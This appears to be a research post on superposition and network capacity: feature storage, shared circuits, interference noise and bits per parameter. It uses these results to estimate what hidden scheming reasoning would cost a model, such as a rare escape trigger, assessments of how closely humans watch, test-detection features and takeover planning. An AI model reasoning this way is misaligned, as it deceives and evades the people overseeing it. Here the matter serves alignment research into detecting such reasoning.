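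### How far the toy model carries over

General assumptions imply that extra capacity is equally valuable at the margin for all features that share dimensions, but the thresholds in the table come from one quadratic toy model. Scherlis and colleagues also studied Elhage and colleagues' toy model, which uses ReLUs and has to recover each feature separately. Features in that model often have a capacity close to 1/2 over a wide range of importances, because they form opposite pairs. With six features in three dimensions, some features shared a dimension even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the others, so high importance doesn't always guarantee a feature a whole dimension.

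The two models also treat identical features differently. In the quadratic model, equally important features that are rare enough to share dimensions all get the same capacity. Guo and colleagues trained the ReLU model on 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, with about 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, the features still split into two groups, one with clear directions and one with almost none. Wider networks represented more features, until at a critical width every feature had a direction. That width grows roughly in proportion to k log(N/k), where N is the total number of features and k is the number active at a time.

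In a network narrower than the critical width, an extra feature may displace one that the task could have used. In a wider network, every feature still has a direction, and the extra one mainly adds a little interference to the others.

Important features are also better isolated in other models of the allocation. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) models neurons that share a limited budget among features of decreasing importance. The best allocation isolates the most important features well and the less important ones only partly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which connects superposition to a loss that falls as 1/m, proposes an arrangement in which the important features keep overlaps of about 1/√m with all others. The remaining features are squeezed into a small angle, where they can overlap strongly with one another. A reasoning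 feature that the task rarely needs could end up in such a crowded region and interfere very little with the important features, but its own readout would be noisy.

### Rarely active and always-on features

Sharing dimensions does less harm when features are rarely active. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. An active feature can make an inactive one look slightly active, or two overlapping features can be active at once and distort each other. A ReLU can often filter out the first kind, as it does with the three arrows when only X is active. The second kind is harder to remove, but for two independent features that are each active with probability p, it happens with probability p². If each is active on one input in 1,000, both are active on only one input in a million. The benefit of storing a feature is proportional to p, so as features become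 rarer, this harm shrinks faster than the benefit.

This pattern does not hold when one of the features is always active. The chance that it coincides with a rare feature is p rather than p², so the harm to the rare feature is proportional to p, as is the benefit of storing it. Making the rare feature rarer therefore no longer reduces the harm relative to the benefit.

The best arrangement of three features in two dimensions can change when one feature becomes active only slightly more often. Suppose features Y and Z are each active on 1% of inputs. The network can place X, Y and Z 120 degrees apart, or it can give X its own dimension and put Y and Z in opposite directions along the other. If X is also active on 1% of inputs, the average error is about 0.00015 with the features 120 degrees apart and 0.0002 with X in its own dimension, so spacing all three evenly is slightly better. If X is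 active on half of all inputs, the error is about 0.0051 with even spacing and still 0.0002 with the separate dimension. The separate dimension becomes the better of the two once X is active on about 1.5% of inputs.

Training makes similar adjustments. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features, each active 5% of the time, in two dimensions, and the features formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the others moved away from it and left it more space. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was rare enough, the network dropped it and stored the other four as two opposite pairs. Guo and colleagues also found that, among thousands of features of unequal frequency, the more frequent ones took up more space, and a narrow network was more likely to represent them.

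In the quadratic model, when the features' kurtosis is 3 or less, the best allocation gives each feature either a whole dimension or nothing. Features that are active on a fraction p of inputs, with uniformly distributed values when active, have a kurtosis of 1.8/p, so they never share dimensions if they are active on at least 60% of inputs. The calculation assumes that all features are equally frequent, so it doesn't directly cover one always-on feature among many rare ones.

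Some evidence also comes from a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), a sparse autoencoder found features that are active on a large share of tokens. The researchers removed the part of the residual stream that these features span and trained a new sparse autoencoder on what was left. It found far fewer frequently active features than one trained after removing an equally large set of rarer features. The frequently active features therefore reflect particular directions in the stream, and many of them form opposite pairs that together describe one direction. The experiment doesn't show that rarer features stay out of those directions, so it only partly supports the idea of dedicated space.

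A schemer's reasoning could include features of both kinds. The signal that it is time to escape would almost never be active, so it could share directions with other features and cause little interference. The assessments that feed into it, such as how closely humans are watching, might be active on many inputs and have a different value each time, so they are the most likely to need nearly a full dimension each.

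A schemer acts on its decision to perform well almost all the time, but if that decision never changes, the network doesn't have to store it in the stream as a feature. It can build the consequences into its biases, which are fixed numbers that a layer adds to its sums. An always-on feature takes up a direction only if later layers depend on how its value varies. A schemer that decided once and stored the decision in its biases would therefore take up less of the stream than one that reconsidered it on every input.

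### When features help one another

Real features often occur together, although the discussion so far has treated them as independent and their interference as noise. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks store such features at right angles if there is room. If there isn't, the networks place them close together, so that each makes the other look more active rather than less. When space is tighter still, two correlated features merge into one direction that represents their sum, and the network loses the difference between them. Features that never occur together tend to end up in opposite directions, where their interference does little harm.

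Later work has shown that interference between correlated features can be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on passages of Wikipedia. Each of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, was a feature, set to 1 if the word appeared in the passage and 0 if it didn't. The networks had to compress each passage's list of 1s and 0s into a much shorter vector, then recover the list from that vector.

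In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the direction for "December" overlapped with the one for "Christmas". When both words appeared in a passage, cross-talk from "December" helped the network recover "Christmas". If a passage mentioned all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so the network didn't falsely detect the word.

The band name "Beatles", a more extreme case, was too rare to get a nearly separate dimension, and the network could hardly recover it when it appeared alone. In real passages, the network recovered more than half of its variance, because related words helped indicate that it was present. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network recovered it better than when it appeared alone. A ReLU and a negative bias suppressed most false alarms when the related words appeared without "Beatles".

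Prieto and colleagues found more of this helpful interference in narrow networks and in networks trained with weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero. Storing d features at nearly full length requires a total squared weight of about d, while a solution that relies on correlations needs only about m. With 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words could be recovered without a ReLU, while 4,073 others needed one. The researchers acknowledge that their setting is much simpler than a language model and that they can't yet predict when helpful interference will outweigh the harmful kind. Still, their findings may explain why Borobia and colleagues found more overlap in trained models than in random ones.

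Extra reasoning that accompanies a task could benefit in the same way. A feature for "this looks like a test" would often be active alongside features for exam questions, scoring instructions and unit tests, which a model may need to do the task well. If its direction overlaps with theirs, their activity helps the network read it, and it takes up less capacity than an unrelated feature that is active equally often. If it were always active with them and to the same degree, it would need no direction of its own.

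But the savings in capacity depend on the feature being predictable from the features that usually appear with it, and a schemer would need the feature most when it isn't predictable. Vompa makes a similar point with "Christmas in July", a combination that a network can't recover from familiar associations. To distinguish a real chance to escape from a trap that closely resembles one, a schemer needs the information that the shared directions leave out. That part of its reasoning would still have to compete for capacity without any savings from sharing.

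## How much does one more circuit disturb the circuits already there?

Before a network can store a feature, a circuit has to compute it. Suppose a language model has one feature for the previous word "Michael" and another for the current word "Jordan". To recall facts about the basketball player, it needs a new feature that is the AND of these two, active only when both are. If features take the values 0 and 1, a single neuron can compute the AND by adding the two values, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. The result is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise.

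A model that recognises millions of names and phrases may need more ANDs than it has neurons. Fitting that many requires computation in superposition, in which each neuron contributes to many circuits and each circuit uses several neurons. An extra circuit can then share neurons with existing circuits instead of replacing one, but this adds noise to their results.

### Why computing takes more room than storing

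The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, because a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. But the number of features it can compute grows only roughly with the square of its width. Each computed feature needs weights that specify which inputs it depends on, and a layer with n inputs and n neurons has only n² weights.

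*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit of this kind by counting. One task is to output a list of features in a different order. A thousand features have 1,000! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 8,530 bits. If each weight holds 4 bits, the network needs at least 2,133 weights, or a matrix of at least 47 by 47. For a million features, the matrix must be about 2,150 by 2,150. A thousandfold increase in features therefore requires about 46 times the width. The width needed just to store the features would only double, because it grows with the logarithm of their number.

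In general, computing M features takes a number of bits at least proportional to M log M, so a network with n neurons per layer can compute at most about n²/log n features. The proof covers reorderings and arbitrary lists of pairwise ANDs, and it holds even if the network makes mistakes on a fixed share (below half) of the inputs considered. It assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. The bound applies to a design that can perform every task of the given type, given suitable weights. A particular task can need far fewer bits, and leaving the features in their original order, for example, needs none.

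Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit. These compute M arbitrary ANDs without error, using about √M log M neurons, and can be stacked to any depth. The construction allows only two active inputs at a time. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the size by a factor that grows as v·2^v, which is more than 10,000 for ten active inputs. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of networks that compute pairwise ANDs, argues that because networks can store much more than they can compute, models probably face strong pressure to compress their computation into as few neurons as possible.

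In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show how to spread each computation across many shared neurons. They connect each neuron to a random set of features and subtract 1 from the sum, so that the neuron activates when at least two features in its set are active. To read the AND of "Michael" and "Jordan", a later layer averages all the neurons that connect to both. Suppose there are 20. If "Michael" and "Paris" are active but "Jordan" is not, only those of the 20 that also connect to "Paris" activate. If just one does, the average is 0.05, close to the correct value of 0.

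If the number of active features stays fixed, about √M neurons (ignoring logarithmic factors) are enough to make the AND of every pair of M features readable with a small error. This holds even when the M features are in superposition. It doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit's limit, because computing every pair is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the ANDs readable. A combination such as "nobody is watching and the server is unlocked" might therefore be readable in a network that doesn't use it. The extra weights a network needs are the ones that pick out this combination from millions of others and act on it.

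In a deep network, small errors in one layer carry into the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with correction layers, which push each value back towards 0 or 1. A network of width n can then imitate a circuit of width about n^1.5, using twice as many layers as the original circuit. This result assumes that features are either on or off and that few are on at any stage, and it allows failures on a negligible fraction of inputs.

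It also describes how the width grows for very large networks, so it gives little guidance on actual sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that one of the logarithmic factors in the single-layer results is about 25 billion for a million features.

### Exact thresholds for reading pairs

In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find the exact constants for a simpler question. They store M on-or-off features along random directions, activate k of them at random, and ask how wide the vector must be for every pairwise AND to be readable in one step. Each AND has a unit that adds the readouts of its two features. Without interference, the sum is 2 when both features are active and 0 or 1 otherwise. Inactive features greatly outnumber active ones and produce the largest accidental readouts, so a cutoff that leaves more room for these errors works better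 than the midpoint of 1.5.

When k is very small compared with M, the required widths are:

| Requirement | Cutoff of 1.5 | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| The average number of wrong outputs approaches zero | 16 k log M | 4 k log M |
| All outputs are almost certainly right | 8 k log M | 2 k log M |

The rows differ because errors come in clusters. If the network badly misreads one feature, it may miscalculate every AND that includes it. A few cases with very many errors can therefore keep the average high even when almost all cases have none. In an extreme simulation, none of the 4,096 random trials had an error, but the calculated average was about 2.8 × 10^19 errors per trial.

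For a million features with 100 active at once, the fuller versions of these formulas give a width of between about 20,600 and 29,500 dimensions for computing all the ANDs in a single step. That is at least about three times the width needed to read the features one at a time, which is about 6,900 dimensions under either requirement with the best cutoff. The 9,100-dimensional stream of the earlier examples is therefore wide enough to read the features but not to compute all the ANDs in one step. These figures are approximate because the formulas are leading-order.

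The quadratic limit on the number of circuits still applies alongside these thresholds, because Li and colleagues count only the width of the stored vector. Each AND needs its own readout unit, so computing the AND of every pair among a million features would take about 500 billion units. Storing the results for another layer would also take more room, since 100 active features produce 4,950 active ANDs.

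### Fitting 2,000 circuits into one network

Reasoning about training would probably take several steps, so the noise from an extra circuit depends on how errors change from layer to layer. Interpretability researchers have worked out how they change in a plain network with no residual stream. Their first attempt got the errors in networks with several layers wrong, and its design would have let those errors grow out of control, but they have since corrected it.

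The network has D neurons per layer and has to run T small circuits, each of which needs d neurons per layer. Only z of the circuits are active on any given input. Suppose D = 10,000, d = 10, T = 2,000 and z = 10. If the circuits didn't share neurons, they would need 20,000 per layer, twice as many as the network has.

To let circuits share neurons, the designers split each layer into d groups of D/d neurons, here ten groups of 1,000. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second into the second group, and so on, so neurons from the same circuit never overlap. Each circuit neuron has S copies within its group, each on a different network neuron. Any two circuits share at most one network neuron per group. The network reads a circuit neuron by averaging its copies.

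The weights between two layers are then a sum over all the circuits:

W = Σ_t E_t w_t U_t.

For circuit t, U_t reads the circuit's values by averaging, w_t applies the circuit's own weights, and E_t writes the results onto its copies in the next layer. The design also changes each circuit's neighbours from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't keep disturbing each other.

The calculation assumes that the circuits' weights are uncorrelated, that the neurons of an inactive circuit all have the value zero, and that a small amount of noise doesn't activate the circuit. The calculation separates three sources of error.

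An active circuit affects the readouts of circuits that share its neurons. For a given circuit neuron, the chance that another circuit shares one of its copies is about S²d/D. If so, the other circuit changes the average over the copies by 1/S of its own value. The mean squared error is therefore S²d/D × 1/S² = d/D, regardless of the number of copies. With z active circuits, an inactive circuit receives noise with variance of about zd/D, or 0.01 in the example. Additional copies don't reduce this variance, but they limit the worst-case error, which is about z/S.

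**Propagation.** Inactive circuits have no signal of their own, but their weights are still in W. In the next layer, these weights process the overlap noise just as they would process a signal, and write the result onto neurons that active circuits also use. Each of the T circuits contributes its noise variance of zd/D, reduced by the average squared overlap of d/D. An active circuit therefore receives noise with a variance of about

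T × d/D × zd/D = zTd²/D².

In the example, this is 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.02. The typical error is the square root of this, about 0.14, compared with signals of about 1.

Interference can turn on a neuron that should be off, or turn off one that should be on. As long as the noise is small, this adds almost nothing to the other errors.

Propagation noise first appears in the second layer, because the first layer has no earlier errors to pass on. The ReLUs keep a neuron at zero if it belongs only to inactive circuits, so noise can reach the next layer only through neurons that active circuits are using. If every neuron passed on its noise, the variance would grow by a factor of Td/D per layer, which is 2 in the example. Instead, noise in inactive circuits stays at about the same level, while noise in active circuits increases by roughly zTd²/D² per layer. By the sixth layer, the variance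 of the noise in active circuits is about 0.10 in the example.

This noise stays small only if T is well below D²/(zd²). Like Adler and Shavit's limit, this one is quadratic in the network's width. It also corresponds to a parameter count, since the circuits have Td² weights per layer in total and the network has D².

### The noise that one more circuit adds

The same formula gives the noise added by an extra circuit with ten neurons per layer. If the circuit is rarely active, T increases by one while z stays almost the same, so the noise variance rises by zd²/D². If it is active on every input, z also increases by one, which adds about Td²/D² more. The network could instead reserve ten neurons in each layer for the always-on circuit. That circuit then wouldn't interfere with the others, but the others would have to share 9,990 neurons per layer instead of 10,000.

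| Change to the network | Increase in noise variance | Relative to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely active circuit that shares neurons | 0.00001 | 0.05% |
| Always-on circuit with its own ten neurons per layer | 0.00004 | 0.2% |
| Always-on circuit that shares neurons | 0.002 | 10% |

An always-on circuit that shares neurons therefore adds as much noise as 200 rarely active ones. Giving it its own neurons reduces this disturbance by a factor of 50. A rarely active circuit, however, would cause four times as much disturbance with its own neurons as with shared ones. Similarly, a frequently active stored feature does best with a dimension to itself.

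Whether a circuit should share neurons or have its own depends on how often it is active. If it is active on a fraction q of inputs, sharing adds about (z + qT)d²/D² to the variance. In the example, this equals the variance added by reserving ten neurons when q is about 1.5%. A typical circuit among the 2,000 is active on 0.5% of inputs, so by this estimate a circuit should have its own neurons once it is active about three times as often as average.

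The table suggests that a schemer's planning for a takeover would hardly disturb its other circuits, because the model would do this planning only when a rare opportunity arose. A check that runs on every input would disturb them much more if it shared their neurons, but training could avoid most of this disturbance by giving the check its own neurons. The formula measures only the extra noise in existing circuits, not how much ten neurons could otherwise have contributed to the task.

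These numbers ignore constant factors, so they are better for comparing the three cases than for predicting the noise in an actual network. They also describe average noise. A network will encounter only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of ten active circuits, but on the worst of them the estimated error is slightly larger than the signal, which has size 1. The 2,000 circuits can therefore work well on typical inputs even though some combinations would make one of them fail.

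### A test with rotating arrows

The researchers tested their theory by setting the weights of a network by hand. The network had 1,000 neurons in each layer and ran 557 circuits, each four neurons wide, so there were about 2.2 times as many circuit neurons as network neurons. Each circuit held an arrow in two dimensions and rotated it by a fixed angle in every layer. Two of its four neurons represented the arrow, and the other two represented a switch that was 1 if the circuit was active and 0 if it wasn't.

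The switch was a late addition. A plain rotation passes on any noise, so it violates the assumption that inactive circuits stay off. With the switch, an inactive circuit outputs zero unless the noise is large enough to turn it on. The switch itself ignores errors below 0.25.

For an arrow of length 1, an error of 1 is no better than guessing the average. The average circuit stayed below this level for the first three of five rotations, or for the first four when only one circuit was active at a time. The worst circuits failed earlier:

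| Active circuits | Rotations for which all 557 circuits beat guessing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

Most of the theory's predictions were accurate as long as the errors were small. In later layers, the noise grew much faster than predicted. Once it exceeded the threshold of an inactive circuit's switch, it turned on neurons that should have been off. These let through more noise, which turned on more neurons. The researchers call this runaway process a "seizure", and they think it starts in the switches of inactive circuits.

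The estimate of 0.00001 for a rare circuit therefore applies only to a network far from this point. Near it, one more circuit could turn on neurons in many others and disturb them far more.

One of the researchers says that the predictions work when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. The network in the test meets this condition only with fewer than 250 circuits, the number that would fit without sharing neurons. Wider networks can meet it even when their circuits share neurons. The example with 10,000 neurons does, with a value of 0.002, but it has ten active circuits, while the test had at most three.

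The test also shows how much constant factors can matter. With three active circuits, zTd²/D² is about 0.027. A more detailed formula for these rotation circuits predicts a noise variance of about 0.28 in the second layer, ten times as much. Part of the difference comes from weights that all the rotation circuits have in common, which make active circuits disturb each other more. This increases the disturbance from an always-on circuit more than that from a rare one, so the true ratio between them could be higher than 200 to 1.

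On the other hand, the researchers were testing a general method, not looking for the best way to rotate arrows. Since each circuit in the test stays on or off throughout, the network could have copied the switches from layer to layer without recalculating them. It could also have used extra layers to remove noise, as in Hänni and colleagues' construction. Removing noise takes up layers that could have done other work, though, and it works by rounding to a fixed set of values, such as 0 and 1, so it can't correct an angle that can take any value.

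### Whether training finds shared circuits

All these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. The best-known attempt to test whether it does began with a small network from Braun and colleagues in 2025. The network had 50 neurons and was trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any one time. Without superposition, a network of this size could handle 50 inputs perfectly and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than that, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

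Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network's inputs passed through a residual stream in which their directions overlapped slightly, so the correct output for one input included small amounts of the others. The network could reduce its loss by learning this accidental mixture. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

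In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained the network on the task without the mixture. With the usual squared error, it again learned half the inputs and ignored the others. When they used the fourth power of the error instead of the square, the network learned all 100 inputs about equally well.

The fourth power penalizes large errors much more than small ones. Suppose a network can make either an error of 1 on one input and none on another, or an error of 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so ignoring one input is better. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so sharing is better. In the experiment, every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, led to sharing.

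In the shared solution, each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked this by moving the activations that one input produced onto another input's neurons. In every pair they tested, this made the second input's output the strongest. The network's loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half the inputs. Its outputs were all somewhat too small, which reduced the interference from active inputs but also made the outputs less accurate.

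Borobia and colleagues found that the loss function had a similar effect in 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons. Networks trained to minimize the fourth power of the error had almost the lowest possible cross-talk, while networks trained with squared error had 19 to 32 times as much.

An extra circuit affects the existing ones differently in the two solutions. In a network that handles 50 inputs and ignores the others, adding a circuit means dropping another and losing its whole value. In a network that shares its neurons, all the existing circuits become slightly noisier. The experiments don't show which solution a language model would reach, because language models minimise a different loss, the negative logarithm of a probability. Like the fourth power, this loss penalises severe mistakes heavily, but it applies to the final prediction and not to the error in each feature.

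There is some evidence from other tasks that trained networks share neurons between computations. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their mechanisms in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. This mechanism sends the inputs of each AND through a channel that shares neurons with other channels. *Computation in superposition* describes a hand-built solution for recognising valid pairs of first and last names, and reports that a trained network partly used the same mechanism.

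The largest error in the calculation above is propagation noise, which appears only from the second layer on, so most of these networks are too shallow to test it. In preliminary experiments, one of the researchers behind the rotation test imitated propagation noise by adding noise to the inputs of single-layer networks. The trained circuits spread over many neurons without this noise, but each used only a few with it. Training seems to respond to noise by limiting how much circuits overlap, as the construction does.

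When circuits share neurons, some overlap always remains, and it adds useless connections to the network's weights. A 2025 note by researchers at Anthropic calls these interference weights. In the 2,000-circuit example, with six copies of each circuit neuron, a circuit neuron shares a network neuron with about 72 other circuits, and each of them affects its readout with a strength of 1/6.

The squares of the 72 strengths add up to 2, compared with 1 for the connection to the circuit's own signal. The network works only because nearly all the neighbouring circuits are inactive at any given time. A neighbour that was always active would disturb the readout on every input. Someone who examined only the weights could also mistake an interference weight for part of a real circuit. For example, a connection between a feature for "this is a test" and a feature the task needs could exist only because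 the two share neurons.

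## Are trained language models short of capacity?

Extra reasoning has an opportunity cost only when a network is short of capacity. In a network with spare weights, its only effect on the task is some interference. Experiments on facts and languages suggest that trained language models are short of capacity, but attempts to count their circuits suggest that the models hold far less than they could.

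### Facts that a model has room for but doesn't learn

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn facts that make up only part of their training text. The researchers wrote biographies of invented people, giving each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because these attributes are random, a model can learn them only by storing them. The researchers mixed the biographies with ordinary web text, rewording each biography every time it appeared, and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then had each model complete sentences about these people and checked, for example, whether it gave the right birth city.

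Accuracy rose sharply once the biographies' share of the training text, or the size of the model, passed a threshold. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of its training text or less, and began to learn them only above about 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, was still near zero at 30% but reached 80% accuracy at 40%. When the share was fixed, accuracy stayed near zero until the model reached a certain size, then quickly rose above 60%.

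The smaller model probably had room for all the biographies. If birth dates span 200 years and each of the other four attributes has 256 options, a biography contains about 48 bits, and 320,000 of them contain about 15 million bits. At the common estimate of 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters can store 140 million bits. The biographies would have taken up about a ninth of that, but the model used the space for web text.

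A lack of repetition doesn't easily explain this result. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer with a 20% share of biographies, so it saw each one about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near zero. Removing some of the biographies worked better. The 410-million-parameter model had learned almost nothing from the full set at shares of up to 30%. When the researchers kept only half the biographies, each one appeared twice as often, and accuracy rose to 37%. Accuracy was 40% when they kept 56% of the biographies, but almost zero when they kept 62.5%.

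The same thresholds appeared when the models were trained to calculate the slope of a line between two points. A model can therefore fail to learn a small procedure, as well as a fact, because it comes up too rarely in training.

### The knapsack account

Gu and colleagues compare a model to a knapsack with limited space, which is best filled by starting with the items that have the most value per unit of space. For a model, the value of a stored bit is how much it lowers the average loss. If a fact matters for one token in 10 million, storing one bit of it lowers the average loss by a ten-millionth of a bit per token.

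Web text offers a long series of patterns of decreasing value. Its loss typically follows a power law, C + A/M^α, where M is the model's capacity in bits and C, A and α are constants. The slope of this curve shows that one more bit spent on web text lowers the loss by αA/M^(α+1). If web text makes up nearly all of the mixture, a fact that comes up with frequency f is worth storing only if

f > αA/M^(α+1).

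The right-hand side is the value of one more unit of capacity. As with features that share dimensions, the best allocation makes the last unit of capacity equally valuable in all its uses. The biographies come up equally often, so they all become worth storing at the same point, which explains the sudden jump.

The formula also predicts how the threshold depends on model size. Gu and colleagues tested this by dividing 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared with different frequencies and finding, for each model size, the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to an exponent of 1.152. That is close to the predicted exponent of 1.283, which comes from the α of 0.283 in the loss curve for web text. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger learns facts that are about 14 times rarer, and each bit of its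 capacity is worth about 14 times less.

Published models follow a similar pattern. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular Wikipedia topics than smaller ones could. The relationship between model size and topic popularity roughly followed a power law, with a slope that differed between families. The researchers had to use page views as a stand-in for how often a topic appears in the training text.

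The close match between the two exponents is good evidence that facts and web text compete for capacity. However, the theory describes the best possible learner, and slow learning may also have contributed. The training needed to reach a given accuracy rose at least exponentially as the share of biographies fell, so a much longer run might have changed some of the results.

A piece of reasoning that never improves a prediction is like a fact with a frequency of zero, so it falls below the threshold in a model of any size. But a larger model loses less by including such reasoning, because the reasoning displaces a rarer fact.

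### How many bits a parameter holds

The knapsack account assumes that a model can store only a limited amount. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit with invented biographies and found that models store about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) points out that the figure is about 1 bit after only 100 exposures. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each didn't reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

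Allen-Zhu and Li also tested mixture-of-experts models. One with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet a dense model with the same total number of parameters had only 1.3 times its capacity. Storage therefore depends much more on how many weights a model has than on how many it uses at once. Extra reasoning in a rarely used expert would still take up space that could have held facts.

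In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random tokens, so there were no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, so a whole sequence takes 704. If a trained model's predictions allow the sequence to be encoded in fewer bits, the difference is how much information the model has stored about it.

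As the researchers trained models on more sequences, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. That is 3.65 bits per parameter. The average across models with 16-bit weights was about 3.5, and the researchers' overall estimate is about 3.6. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average by less than 10%, so most of the bits in a weight don't store any training data.

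The exact figure depends on the model and how it was trained. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method on another family of transformers and found only 0.78. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model, hold up to about 2 bits per parameter. All these figures are lower bounds on what the architectures could hold, since gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

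By any of these estimates, a modern model can store only a tiny part of its training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token.

In one study, small models trained on real text memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity, and only then began to generalise. One possible explanation, which the researchers mention, is that a full model has to save space by sharing information between passages. If so, today's models fill up early in training and have to keep sharing information from then on.

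The value of extra capacity depends on how useful the next bit would be, not on how many bits fit into the model. Even a full model could gain very little from more capacity if all the facts it leaves out are rare.

### Languages that compete for space

Multilingual models show similar competition on ordinary text. When a model of fixed size learns more languages, it often gets worse at each of them, an effect called the curse of multilinguality. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in 774 training experiments. Multilingual models had a higher loss in each language than single-language models of the same size. The gap grew with the number of languages and shrank as the models got larger.

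In the formula that Longpre and colleagues fitted to their results, the part of the loss caused by limited model size grows as K^0.11, where K is the number of languages. The part caused by limited data shrinks as K^(−0.04), because training on one language helps the model with others. Doubling the number of languages therefore raises the first part by about 8% and lowers the second by about 3%.

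Many such comparisons keep the total amount of training the same, so adding languages leaves less text for each. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the data and compute for each language fixed. Its models, which process text as images, still got worse at their original four languages on all five benchmarks when more languages were added. A larger model trained on the full set of languages recovered the losses and had the best results on every benchmark. One would expect these results if the languages had been competing for capacity.

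Other studies are less clear about the cause. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), performance fell about 40% from its peak as the number of languages a model handled rose to 12, and 52% when the total amount of data was fixed. The experiment can't separate the effects of fewer parameters per language, less training on each language, and interference between languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) raised the number of languages in a 3-billion-parameter model from 25 to 400. It concludes that the number of languages matters less than the model's capacity and the quality and distribution of the data, and proposes the name "curse of capacity".

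Together, these results suggest that diverting capacity from a model's task increases its loss, but only slightly. Learning a language takes far more weights than extra reasoning that uses a few dozen neurons, yet doubling the number of languages raises one part of the loss by only 8%. Languages share much of what they need, such as facts about the world, so adding one takes less capacity than learning it alone would. Extra reasoning that has little in common with the task would share less, so it would save less capacity.

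### Counting the circuits in a real model

The main evidence against a shortage of capacity comes from looking inside trained models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Shi and colleagues point out that such neurons also appear in models with spare capacity, so their presence doesn't show that a network has run out of room. A better test is to count how many separate computations a model's weights contain.

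Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed a method that does this by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A second network predicts which pieces matter for each token, and the method penalises it for choosing many. The model must then give nearly the same output when any combination of the other pieces is removed or weakened, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

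The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but the model turned out to use only 9,972, and about 205 of them mattered for a typical token. The counts below include the attention part of each layer as well as the MLP:

| Layer | Neurons | Pieces in use | Pieces that matter for a typical token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,072 | 3,709 | 45 |
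| Second | 3,072 | 848 | 19 |
| Third | 3,072 | 1,943 | 50 |
| Fourth | 3,072 | 3,472 | 92 |
| Total | 12,288 | 9,972 | 205 |

The limit on the number of pieces doesn't explain the low total. When the researchers varied the limit from half to four times its original value, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

Bushnaq had noticed the same thing in early work on models such as GPT-2 Small, whose layers rarely seemed to contain more pieces than neurons. He doubted that any current model comes close to the theoretical maximum of about one circuit per weight. That maximum would be about 28 million circuits for the four-layer model, or 2,800 times the number of pieces found in it.

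One possible reason is that many of the facts a model stores can share circuits. "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "What is the capital of France?" are both answered by "Paris", so the model can use the same neurons to produce that answer. Many facts might then need only a few general circuits.

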